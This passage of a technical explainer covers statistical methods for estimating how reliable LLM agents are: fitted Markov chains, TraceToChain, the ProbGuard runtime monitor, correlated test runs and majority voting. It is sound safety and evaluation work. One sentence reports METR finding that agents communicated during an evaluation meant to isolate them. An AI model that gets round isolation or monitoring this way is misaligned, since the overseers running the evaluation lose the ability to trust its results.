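| Fit a chain to recorded runs | The chain's states contain everything that matters for the next step | Only the fitted chain, unless the engineer adds the error of the fit |

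Counting malfunctions doesn't require the Markov property, but each new question requires new runs. The shop can't use a count of 4 malfunctions in 1,000 runs to work out how likely a particular half-finished conversation is to end in a malfunction, or how a guard on payments would change the malfunction rate. It could calculate both from an accurate chain without running the system again.

### A learned policy in a known environment

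A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A Markov decision process doesn't specify which action is taken. Once a policy does, the only remaining choice is the random draw of the next state, so the result is a Markov chain. In *deep statistical model checking*, the policy is a trained neural network. The model checker simulates the environment by passing the current state to the network, applying the action it returns and drawing the next state at random. This requires only the network's outputs. If the network picks an action that is impossible in the current state, the chain moves to an extra absorbing state called "stalled", so the mistake is visible in the results.

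The method dates from 2020, and its developers published a larger evaluation in 2022. They used Racetrack, a game in which a car drives across a grid from a start line to a finish line. In each step, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons can change the car's speed by at most one unit along each axis. The attempt fails with probability 20%, leaving the speed unchanged. For each cell of the track, the checker estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The number of runs varied from cell to cell, so the program evidently used the results to decide when to stop. With most interval rules this lowers coverage, so the actual coverage may be slightly below 95%.

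The crash probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest track but above 50% over large areas of the other two. The developers then raised the chance of a failed action to 50%, removed the network, and used an exhaustive checker to compute the best result that any policy could achieve on the same road. The network came close to this optimum only near the finish line, so elsewhere its choices added to the risk from the slippery road.

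Crash and success probabilities for individual cells also revealed faults that were not visible in the training statistics. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the network's average reward rose slightly, but its probability of reaching the finish from one area near the start fell below 25%. On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the start line had found the lower route first and never learned the upper one.

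The method scales well to large models. The finest version of one track had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly grew with the size of the track, and the time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the track's size. Half-trained networks needed the most runs, because a few runs are enough to estimate the probability of a crash when a network nearly always crashes or nearly always arrives.

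All these results describe the network inside the model, where it receives its exact position and speed and there is no other traffic. For the refund agent, the shop could write down exact rules for the order database and the payment system, but it has no such rules for customers. It could model a customer as a small chain that picks a prepared message at each turn and gives up with some probability. The agent's choices are random too, which is fine as long as the model's state includes the conversation so far. The shop could then raise the share of customers who lie and see how the estimate changes, but it would still apply only to customers who send nothing but the prepared messages.

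### Fitting error and sampling error

To fit a chain, an engineer labels every recorded step, counts how often each label follows each other one, and divides each count by its row total. Suppose the refund agent really behaves like the original four-state chain, which has a malfunction probability of 4.55% with no limit on the number of steps. The shop records 220 runs and gets these counts.

| From | to working | to degraded | to success | to malfunction |
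|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | 1,116 | 70 | 214 | 0 |
| degraded | 64 | 30 | 0 | 6 |

The fitted probability of moving from degraded to malfunction is 6/100, or 6%, which is below the true value of 10% by chance. A batch of 220 runs has 10 malfunctions on average, but about one batch in eight has six or fewer. Solving the fitted chain gives a malfunction probability of 2.73%.

If the shop simulates the fitted chain a million times, it gets a 95% interval of about 2.70% to 2.76%. This interval contains the fitted chain's malfunction probability but not the agent's, because the shop's knowledge of the agent still comes from 220 runs. A billion simulations would narrow the interval, and an exact solution would eliminate simulation error, but neither would add information about the agent. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 6 malfunctions in 220 runs is 1.0% to 5.8%, which contains the agent's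 true malfunction probability.

A fitted chain can contain errors that simulating it cannot correct. The recorded runs may be too few, or unrepresentative by chance. Recording more runs reduces this error, and an interval estimate can account for it. The state labels may also omit something that affects the next step, and recording more runs does not correct that error.

The fitted chain's malfunction probability of 2.73% equals 6/220, the observed fraction of malfunctions. The two always match when the chain is fitted with plain counts from finished runs and has no step limit, even if the agent violates the Markov property. Recorded runs leave each state as often as they enter it, counting the start of a run as an entry. The fitted chain keeps this balance, so its expected number of visits to each state equals the average in the recorded runs. If the shop only wants to know how often the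 agent malfunctions, fitting a chain adds nothing to counting. For the same reason, a match between the chain's overall malfunction probability and the observed fraction is not evidence that the chain is right.

### What the states leave out

A language model is a Markov chain if the state is its full context, since nothing else affects the probabilities for the next token. For an agent, the state must also include the databases and anything else its tools can read. But the context grows with every token, so no run returns to an earlier state. Almost every state would occur only once in the records, and one observation is too few to estimate the probabilities of what follows it.

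*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* builds such a chain for very short texts, with probabilities taken from the model itself instead of from counts. At each step, its program keeps the most likely next tokens until they reach a chosen share of the probability, such as 80%, or a maximum number, such as 15. It sends the rest to a terminal state. For five tokens from the model Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours to build and check. The probability that the text leaned towards male terms was 3.65%, which is a lower bound because the program doesn't follow the texts it discards. If every step keeps exactly 80%, only 33% of the probability is left after five tokens.

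Most engineers instead use *state abstraction*, which gives the same label to many different situations. The simplest case merges working and degraded into one label, "open". In a batch of 220 runs with exactly the expected counts, 1,500 steps start from open, of which 210 lead to success and 10 to malfunction. The fitted chain has a malfunction probability of 10/1,500, or 0.67%, at every step from open.

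| Steps allowed | True malfunction probability | Chain with one label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 1.05% | 1.72% |
| 10 | 3.38% | 3.61% |
| 40 | 4.54% | 4.54% |

The estimate is 64% too high over three steps. Over 40 steps the error disappears, because nearly all runs have ended by then and the balance of counts determines the estimate. The chain is least accurate for a conversation in progress. It gives a risk of 0.67% at the next step regardless of what has happened, but the true risk is zero in the working state and 10% in the degraded state.

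Labels such as "plan" and "tool call" can omit information that affects later steps. If the agent accepted a false delivery date in step 2, the label "tool call" in step 9 doesn't record it, though the false date may determine whether the agent pays. A chain with few labels can satisfy the Markov property only if the missing details don't affect what comes next.

### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a chain to an agent's recorded runs and tests whether the chain is adequate.

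1. Describe each step by a list of numbers, based on the type of tool, whether the step is a retry, and any error code. A language model that turns the agent's written reasoning into numbers can replace these rules.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the states. The program starts with every step on its own and keeps merging the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. It chooses the number of clusters by how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.
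3. Count the transitions between clusters, and from clusters to success or failure, and add 1 to every count.
4. Run two tests of fit and calculate intervals for the probabilities.

With m clusters, the estimated probability of moving from i to j is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (cᵢ + m + 2)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j and cᵢ is the number of all moves out of i. The added 1, called *Laplace smoothing*, prevents the chain from treating a move as impossible just because no run has made it.

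Smoothing does little harm when every outcome is common, but it inflates estimates for rare malfunctions because it adds an imaginary malfunction to every cluster. With the expected counts from 220 runs, it raises the refund chain's malfunction probability from 4.55% to 5.23%. For an agent with five clusters, all about equally risky, 300 runs without a malfunction would give an estimate of about 5/310, or 1.6%, and the shop would reject the agent because of the five added malfunctions.

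The *order test* asks whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. A model that uses two states is called a second-order chain, and it always fits the records at least as well, because it has more probabilities to adjust. The test therefore uses the Akaike information criterion, which charges for each extra one:

Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probability that each model gives to the records, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of free probabilities. The program keeps the ordinary, first-order chain if Δ is positive. With five clusters, the second-order chain has up to 120 more free probabilities, so it has to raise the logarithm by more than 120 to be chosen.

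The *first-passage test* compares the distribution of step counts in successful runs with the distribution that the fitted chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes both tests.

To check the tests, the researchers generated records from chains they had designed. The two tests together accepted all 30 batches of 300 runs from a first-order chain with five states. The researchers also generated 15 batches from a second-order chain, which the program should reject. The first-passage test alone rejected none of these, and the order test rejected all 15. With only 15 batches, the first-passage test's true rejection rate could be as high as 18%, but even that is too low to rely on this test alone.

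The merged refund chain suggests why. Its predicted distribution of the time to success is always within 1.1 percentage points of the true one. The first-passage test would need about 15,000 successful runs for a gap that small to be significant. The test also leaves out the timing of failures, which is what the shop cares about.

The order test can also miss dependence on older steps, because it checks only one additional step back. If an agent strictly alternates between "plan" and "tool call", the label before a tool call is always "plan", so the earlier label adds no information. The first-order chain therefore passes the test, even though a false claim that the agent accepted eight steps earlier can still determine the outcome.

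In the main validation, the researchers generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, fitted a chain to half of each framework's runs and compared its predictions with the other half. They defined the held-out error as the largest difference, over all d up to 50, between the predicted and observed fractions of runs that had succeeded within d steps. This error was at most 0.053, with a median of 0.048, and all seven chains passed both tests.

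The held-out runs were synthetic, generated from absorbing Markov chains, with some noise added to the description of each step and about 5% of the runs cut short. The experiment shows that the program can recover a chain when one exists. It is not evidence that real agents behave like chains with five or six states, as the researchers acknowledge. They wanted to use real records, but the public collection on which they based their frameworks lacks the necessary detail about each step.

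An error of 0.053 is 5.3 percentage points, more than five times the shop's 1% limit. Much of it may be noise, since a fraction near 50% measured over 200 runs has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A test this small can't show whether the method is accurate enough for that limit.

TraceToChain calculates a Bayesian credible interval and a *bootstrap* interval for each transition probability. The Bayesian calculation starts from equal weight on all possibilities. For the bootstrap, the program repeatedly draws a new batch from the recorded runs, with replacement, and refits the chain. Both intervals were typically about 0.1 wide. For the "retry" state of one framework, the estimated probability of going straight to success was 3.4%, with a credible interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Both kinds of interval reflect the limited number of runs but not badly chosen states. The bootstrap is also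 weak on rare events, because if no recorded run malfunctioned, no redrawn batch will contain a malfunction.

### ProbGuard's guarantee

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a fitted chain to warn of danger while an agent is running. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no questions, and each combination of answers is a state. For a household robot, the questions might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Three questions give at most eight states. The program counts transitions in recorded runs and smooths the counts by adding 1 only to transitions that the expert considers possible. During operation, it looks up the current state and uses PRISM to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the program stops the agent or adds a warning to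 its prompt.

ProbGuard comes with a "probably approximately correct" error guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result computed from the fitted chain differs from the true chain's result by at most ε. In the proof, errors in the transition probabilities grow by at most a factor of B in the final result, so it is enough to estimate those probabilities to within ε/B. With enough visits to a state, its estimates are this accurate, except with probability δ divided by the number of states. By the union bound, the estimates for all states are then this accurate at once, except with probability δ.

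In the refund chain, a run visits the working state 6.4 times on average. If the fitted chain gives that state a 1% chance of malfunction when the true chance is zero, the error counts at every visit and raises the total malfunction probability by 6.4 percentage points. A factor like B comes from this accumulation, and B is much larger for chains that stay in the same state for a long time.

The number of visits that the guarantee requires for each state is at most

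(1.1 · B)² · ln(2/δ′) / (2ε²)

where δ′ is δ divided by the number of states. Apart from the factor with B, this is Okamoto's formula. The version that Wang and colleagues use is somewhat lower when one transition dominates. For their household chains, B lay between 1 and 481, and an error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence required between 530 and about 100,000 runs. For self-driving cars, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, which would multiply the number of visits by more than 10¹⁴. Wang and colleagues therefore dropped the smoothing for cars and settled for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. It needs 185 to 1,016 runs. The lower figure is Okamoto's number for the same error and confidence, so here the chain has no advantage over counting.

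The experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee did not apply to any of the fitted chains. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test the monitor with a realistic amount of data. With 30 runs, Okamoto's bound allows an error of 25 percentage points either way.

More runs alone would not be enough, because the guarantee compares the fitted chain with a true chain that has the same states. If the expert's questions leave out something that matters, no such chain exists, and Wang and colleagues say the guarantee does not cover this case. The recorded runs must also reflect real use, but by default the program draws inputs uniformly instead of from an operational profile. The program also checks after every run whether it has enough data, but the proof as printed allows for only one such check. Kueffner and colleagues found the same mistake in earlier work on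 decision processes.

The monitor reduced unsafe behaviour when Wang and colleagues tested it on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on the language model GPT-4o mini.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
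| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent if below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold removed 94% of the unsafe runs but also more than four fifths of the completed tasks. A warning was the better compromise because it cut unsafe runs by 65% and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as before.

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't contain a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, and in seven scenarios it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, where the false-alarm rate was 100%, so its length isn't evidence that the monitor can predict violations early.

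A monitor can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong, as long as they rank states correctly by how dangerous they are. The shop needs accurate probabilities, because it has to know whether the malfunction probability is 0.8% or 3%. Wang and colleagues measured warning times, unsafe runs and completed tasks, but they did not check whether situations with a predicted risk of, say, 50% went wrong half the time.

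### Hidden states and interval probabilities

Researchers fitted Markov chains to learned systems before language-model agents existed. In *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, Dong, Zhao and Huang modelled a robot by its distance from the nearest obstacle. The states ranged from more than three metres, through bands such as two to three metres and one to two metres, down to a crash. They estimated the transition probabilities from test runs and, instead of calculating a confidence interval, chose a number of runs at which the results had settled. This shows that more runs would change little, but not that distance alone is enough to define a state. It probably isn't, because a robot 1.5 metres from a wall is in more danger if it is driving towards the wall than away from it.

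One remedy is to let the chain have states that an observer cannot see. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) learn such *hidden Markov models* from simulated runs, where the true state is available. During operation, the monitor receives only noisy observations and estimates from them which hidden states are likely. The shop could do something similar. Its simulator stores whether each customer's claim is false, so it can record when the agent has accepted a false claim, which nobody can see in a live conversation.

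Skurka and colleagues also replace each transition probability with an interval and calculate the risk using the worst values within the intervals. If the true system has the same states and its probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor never reports less risk than an ideal monitor with the same observations. This caution widens the range of estimates. Suppose the shop has the expected counts from 220 runs and puts 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals on the probabilities of moving from working to degraded and from degraded to malfunction. Taking the best and worst values of both gives a malfunction probability between 1.7% and 10.3%, compared with 2.2% to 8.2% for the ordinary interval based on 10 malfunctions in 220 runs.

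Little of this work concerns language-model agents. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists only two systems that apply probabilistic model checking to an agent's plans, ProbGuard and AgentGuard. AgentGuard, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent is running, is not among the survey's 38 studies. The true number of such systems is higher than two. When the survey's team repeated its search in September 2026, it found ten eligible papers that the original search had missed, including AgentGuard's. The 38 studies also do not include TraceToChain or TriCEGAR (2026), which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* mentions as another program that learns a Markov model from recorded runs.

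TraceToChain's validation used artificial runs, and ProbGuard's tests did not compare predicted risks with observed frequencies. The shop could make this comparison on its own runs by fitting a chain to half of them and predicting malfunctions in the other half. It should predict malfunctions within the first few steps, or after particular events such as a disputed delivery date, because the total number of malfunctions would roughly match the prediction even if the chain's states were badly chosen. If the predicted probability is 1%, the shop should expect about 10 malfunctions in 1,000 held-out runs, give or take 3. A test of this size could detect an error of a factor of three, but not an error of a fifth.

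## When runs are not independent

Every confidence bound given so far for the refund agent requires the test runs to be independent. This requirement is easy to confuse with the claim that the steps within a run are independent, or that deployed copies of an agent fail independently.

| Claim | What needs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a run are independent | No estimate that counts complete runs | The agent accepts a false delivery date in step 2 and pays because of it in step 9 |
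| Test runs are independent | The standard confidence bounds | A server fault affects every run of one afternoon |
| Deployed copies fail independently | Claims about backup agents and about failures across a fleet | A reviewing agent built on the same model believes the same lie |

### Steps that depend on earlier steps

Each step of a refund conversation depends on the steps before it, but this does not invalidate the estimate, because each run adds only a single 0 or 1 to the count. In the four-state chain, for example, the agent can malfunction at the next step only from the degraded state, so the steps are strongly dependent. Two runs that start separately and share nothing are still independent of each other.

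Standard "probably approximately correct" bounds require independent runs, but the steps within a run can depend on each other. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) miss this distinction in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They want three separate layers of safety checks around an agent, each with a known probability of working. They argue that the bounds cannot supply these probabilities because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier context, which violates independence. However, if a tester scores each layer once per run and the runs are independent, a Clopper–Pearson interval is valid for each layer.

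Bensalem and colleagues also call token sampling non-stationary because the same instructions can produce different plans. Different outputs don't show that the underlying probabilities are changing, since a fair coin also gives different results while its probability of heads stays the same.

Their objection does hold when somebody counts steps as trials. In the earlier example, 220 runs of the refund agent contained 1,500 steps, but a bound based on 1,500 independent trials could be badly wrong if one false delivery date affects ten steps in a row. It also holds for an agent that works on a single task for weeks, because the tester has one long record instead of many runs. For dependent records, Bensalem and colleagues suggest martingale bounds, which allow each step to depend on earlier steps.

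### Causes that test runs share

Test runs become dependent when they share a condition that affects their outcomes. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives as examples the prompt template, the state of a cache (stored results that a system reuses) and task difficulty. Sharing a server, a model version or a set of test tasks can also make runs dependent. How much this harms the estimate depends on how often the condition changes.

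Suppose the model's server is in a bad state 10% of the time. The agent malfunctions in 5.5% of runs when the server is in this state and in 0.5% of runs otherwise, which makes 1% overall. If the server's state varies at random from one run to the next, every run has a 1% chance of a malfunction, independently of the others, and 299 runs are all clean 5% of the time. If the server instead stays in one state for the whole test, the probability of 299 clean runs is

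0.9 × 0.995²⁹⁹ + 0.1 × 0.945²⁹⁹ = 20%

This is four times the error rate the shop planned for. The clean runs are still good evidence of how the agent behaves on a server in that day's state, but not of how it behaves in the other state.

Disputed deliveries may also be far riskier than simple returns, but the runs stay independent if each one draws a new request from the operational profile. If the shop instead writes 30 requests and repeats each ten times, it has 300 runs but only 30 requests, and the results depend heavily on which 30 it wrote.

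Serving faults are a well-documented shared cause. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report on the company's Claude models, links to a postmortem on three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The routing was also "sticky", so someone whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get that server again. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. According to InfoQ (2025), the faults at first looked like normal variation in performance.

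A customer who tested an agent in the second week of August could easily have missed this fault, and one who tested only in the worst hour would have overstated its effect. Sticky routing adds a further risk, because a test program that sends all its runs through one session may use the same server throughout.

Requests are linked even on a healthy server, because it processes several users' requests together in groups whose size depends on how busy it is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the group size changes the order in which the server adds up numbers. Computers round at each step, so a different order can give a slightly different total and, occasionally, a different next token. Lu (2025), in *Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab that sent 1,000 identical requests to the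 model Qwen3-235B. The model gave 80 different answers, even though the temperature was zero, a setting at which it always chooses its most likely token. The experiment did not measure whether a busy server gives worse answers.

LMSYS describes software that removes this variation, so the same request at temperature zero always gets the same answer. That helps engineers reproduce a fault, but 1,000 repeats of one request then count as a single observation, so the shop has to vary the requests.

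Runs can also affect each other directly. If all runs share one copy of the order database, a refund in one run changes the data the next run reads. The evaluation group METR reported that agents had communicated during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them from each other (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

### Why shared causes make a test too lenient

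*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves two inequalities about repeated trials with a shared cause. Let s be the probability that a trial succeeds given the cause, and let r be the average of s over all causes. Once the cause is fixed, the trials are independent, so all k of them succeed with probability sᵏ. Over all causes, the probability that all k succeed is the average of sᵏ. Independent trials with the same overall success rate would all succeed with probability rᵏ.

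The average of sᵏ is never less than rᵏ. The curve sᵏ bends upwards, so it lies on or above its tangent at r:

sᵏ ≥ rᵏ + k·rᵏ⁻¹·(s − r)

The average of s − r is zero, so averaging both sides leaves rᵏ on the right. The same argument with 1 − s in place of s shows that all k trials fail at least as often as independence predicts, so the probability that at least one succeeds is no higher than independence predicts. With two or more trials, these probabilities match what independence predicts only if the cause does not affect s.

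For example, suppose the agent settles 90% of simple returns and 50% of disputed deliveries, and half of all requests are of each kind. The overall rate is 70%. If the shop runs the agent three times on each request, the two methods of calculation give:

| Event | If the three runs were independent | With the request as a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All three runs succeed | 34.3% | 42.7% |
| At least one run succeeds | 97.3% | 93.7% |

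Agent benchmarks report these two quantities as pass^k and pass@k. A developer who calculates them from the overall rate of 70% will underestimate pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, and overestimate pass@k, the chance that at least one does.

The inequality for "all succeed" also applies to the shop's test if a success means a run without a malfunction. A shared cause can only increase the chance that all 299 runs succeed, so a bad configuration passes more often than planned, as in the server example.

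*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends checking for hidden correlation by comparing the observed rate of "all succeed" with the rate that independence predicts. Here the gap is 8.4 percentage points. This check can detect a cause that varies between groups of trials. But if the server was in its good state for the whole test, every group had the same success rate, so the expected gap is practically zero.

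### What dependent runs are worth

Suppose the shop runs its tests in batches of m, with a new server state for each batch. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same batch. Each of the m outcomes has variance p(1 − p), and each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ·p(1 − p). Dividing the total by m² gives the variance of the batch's malfunction rate:

[p(1 − p)/m] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

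The second factor, the *design effect*, is the amount by which dependence between runs multiplies the variance of an estimate. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would produce an equally precise estimate. With batches of 100 runs and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so 10,000 runs give about the same precision as 1,681 independent runs.

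A correlation of 0.05 is substantial when malfunctions are rare. If p is 1% and one run malfunctions, every other run in its batch has a 5.95% probability of malfunctioning. In the server example, ρ is only about 0.023, yet 10,000 runs in batches of 100 estimate p about as precisely as 3,077 independent runs.

As the number of runs per batch, m, grows, the equivalent number of independent runs approaches the number of batches divided by ρ. With 100 batches and ρ = 0.05, it cannot exceed 2,000, however many runs each batch contains.

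In the extreme case, the runs in a batch either all pass or all fail, so ρ is 1 and each batch counts as a single observation. The shop requires 615 clean runs per configuration when it tests all 24. If those runs came in 15 batches of 41, it would have only 15 observations. At 95% confidence, 15 clean batches show only that the chance of a bad batch is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18%. With the correction for 24 configurations, the limit is 34%.

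A recent experiment came close to this extreme. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard statements from saved web pages of the European Chemicals Agency, running each model ten times on each of nine substances. On the seven substances with two or more hazard statements, the weakest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 30 of 70 runs. It failed every run on three of these substances and none on the other four.

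Treating the 70 runs as independent gives a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 31% to 55% for this model's failure probability. Counting each substance once, with 3 failures in 7, gives 10% to 82%. The repeats show the model is consistent but add almost no information about how it would do on other substances. Even the wider interval assumes the seven substances are a random sample, but Tunctürk and colleagues say they chose them ad hoc. They put the effective size of their whole sample of 267 usable calls between 9 and 267.

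### Agents that fail together

Claims about several deployed copies need an assumption about whether the copies' failures are related, unless the claim is only about the expected number of forbidden refunds. At a malfunction probability of 1%, 1,000 requests a day lead to 10 forbidden refunds on average either way. But if the server's state lasts all day, the shop will see about 5 on most days and 55 on one day in ten. If failures were independent, a day with even 30 would practically never happen.

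Joint failures matter most when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the refund agent wrongly approves a payment in 4% of runs, and a second agent that reviews the payments makes mistakes in 5%. If their mistakes were independent, a forbidden refund would get past both in 0.2% of runs, well within the 1% target. If the reviewer accepts every false claim that the first agent accepts, a forbidden refund gets past both in 4% of runs.

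In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail on the same task. They preregistered the hypotheses, sample sizes and main measure of their main experiment, which had 18,000 "missions" from retail and finance, such as applying refund policies. A program scored the answers. In each mission, one agent handed its work to another. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small 24B. The second ran on the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor, with 6,000 missions for each.

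| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Share of missions with any failure where both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Other model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Other model, other vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.4% |

When both agents used the same model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of these. Changing the second model reduced the overlap significantly, but the agents still failed together about twice as often as independent agents would. Some of this excess probably comes from the handoff, since a bad answer from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But changing the model also reduced the association in two secondary experiments in which the agents worked separately. The weakest association in the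 study was between two agents that worked separately on models from different vendors, and even there the odds that one failed were 18.5 times as high when the other failed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that changing the vendor as well would reduce the association further. The prediction failed, and the share in the last column is higher for the other vendor. They explain that the smaller model from the same vendor fails more often on its own, which lowers the share without making its failures less related to the first agent's. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to differences in failure rates, does not differ significantly between the two vendors. They disclose that they chose to emphasise the odds ratio only after seeing the data. With one substitute model from each vendor, the experiment provides little evidence about vendors in general. It also cannot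 separate the effect of using a different model from that of using a weaker or stronger one.

The same study found almost no dependence between missions, even though the agents within each mission were not independent. The largest design effect, measured from the order in which the missions ran, was 1.15, so ordinary confidence intervals for the failure rates are only slightly too narrow. But all the missions ran within about four hours on one day, one experimental condition after another, and this measurement would not detect a server fault that lasted the whole four hours.

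Dependence between agents can also be helpful. For two agents that fail with probabilities a and b, let c be the covariance of their failures, which is positive if they tend to fail together. Then

probability that both fail = ab + c

probability that both succeed = (1 − a)(1 − b) + c

When both agents used the same model, both succeeded in 59.7% of missions, while independence predicts 38.1%, so c was 21.6 percentage points. A chain of agents that works only if every agent succeeds therefore does better than independence predicts, but a system with a backup, which fails only if both agents fail, does worse. Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence under positive correlation makes all their bounds pessimistic. This is right for their three layers, because their system is safe only if every layer works, but it would be wrong for layers meant to catch each other's failures.

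### Voting

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, propose to make agents reliable by giving the same small task to several of them and taking a majority vote. Their target is 3.4 errors per million, a standard from manufacturing. If agents have independent errors with probability 5%, a majority of five is wrong with probability

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.116%

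With 13 agents the figure is about one in a million. Patel and colleagues justify assuming independence on the grounds that the agents use different random seeds and temperatures. However, they report error correlations of 0.42 when the agents are most alike, 0.18 when temperatures vary, and about 0.08 when the models come from different families.

Patel and colleagues' formula for correlated errors assumes that all agents are right or wrong together with probability ρ, and that their errors are otherwise independent. With ρ = 0.08 and an error rate of 5%, the vote is wrong at least 0.08 × 5% = 0.4% of the time, or 4,000 times per million, no matter how many agents take part. For 13 agents, the formula gives a tolerable correlation of only about 0.00005. Patel and colleagues conclude that a correlation of up to 0.99 would be tolerable for 11 agents, but their expression for the limit is one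 minus the correct one.

Correlations between pairs don't determine how often a majority fails, so the vote can be wrong in more than 0.4% of tasks. Thirteen agents can have the same error rate and the same correlation between every pair if a random group of seven is wrong together in 2.3% of tasks. If all seven give the same wrong answer, the vote is also wrong in 2.3% of tasks.

Tunctürk and colleagues also tested a majority vote, which kept each hazard statement that at least two of their three models reported. The vote failed one of 90 runs, while the best model, GPT-5-mini, failed none of its 90. From the three models' separate results, the team estimated that the vote would fail on 3.6% to 6.2% of requests, compared with 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model alone. These ranges cover estimates under different Bayesian priors and do not include the full sampling uncertainty. The vote protected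 against the weakest model's failures, but two weak models can outvote a strong one.

When the team repeated the analysis with one result per substance, the ranges widened to 4.8–40.7% for the vote and 0.4–33.5% for the best model. They overlap so much that we can't tell which is better. The runs also give little information about whether the models fail together. If the two weaker models failed independently, we would expect both to fail in about three runs, and there were no such runs. But one of them failed on only one substance and the other on three, and with seven substances there is a 4 in 7 chance that these don't overlap.

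The voting rule can also fail, and adding agents doesn't make that less likely. If it failed on 5% of requests, voting would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. The vote failed once in the experiment, because a server error dropped the request to one model. The other two then had to agree, and one of them left out a hazard statement.

### Bounds that allow any correlation

Even without assuming independence, the failure rates of separate agents limit how often they can all succeed together, but often only loosely. If two agents each succeed 60% of the time, both succeed between 20% and 60% of the time. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, there may be no task on which all four succeed.

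Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow the range with a *linear program*, a method for finding the smallest or largest value of a sum under linear constraints. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, and the probability of each pattern is an unknown in the program.

1. Measure how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds together, and, if possible, how often each group of three does.
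2. Put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each of these rates, dividing the permitted error among them.
3. Among all sets of 16 probabilities that fit the intervals, find the one in which all four agents succeed least often.

The result is a lower bound on the probability that all agents succeed, and it holds for any dependence between them. In 717 missions with four agents running on the same model, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The bound was 24.6% using data on single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding data on groups of three.

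The program is useful until someone runs the complete system, after which simple counting works better. Counting gives a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound of about 50% for the observed 53.3%. For the same reason, the shop should treat the refund agent and its reviewer as one configuration, run them together and count forbidden refunds. It then needs no assumption about joint failures.

Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case with three agents in which such a model exactly matches each agent's success rate and each pair's joint success rate, but gives a 39.2% probability that all three succeed when the true value is 33.0%. They then used the model to calculate nominal 95% lower bounds, which were below the true value in 36% of attempts with 250 missions and only 1% with 2,000. As with a badly chosen Markov chain, more data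 made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

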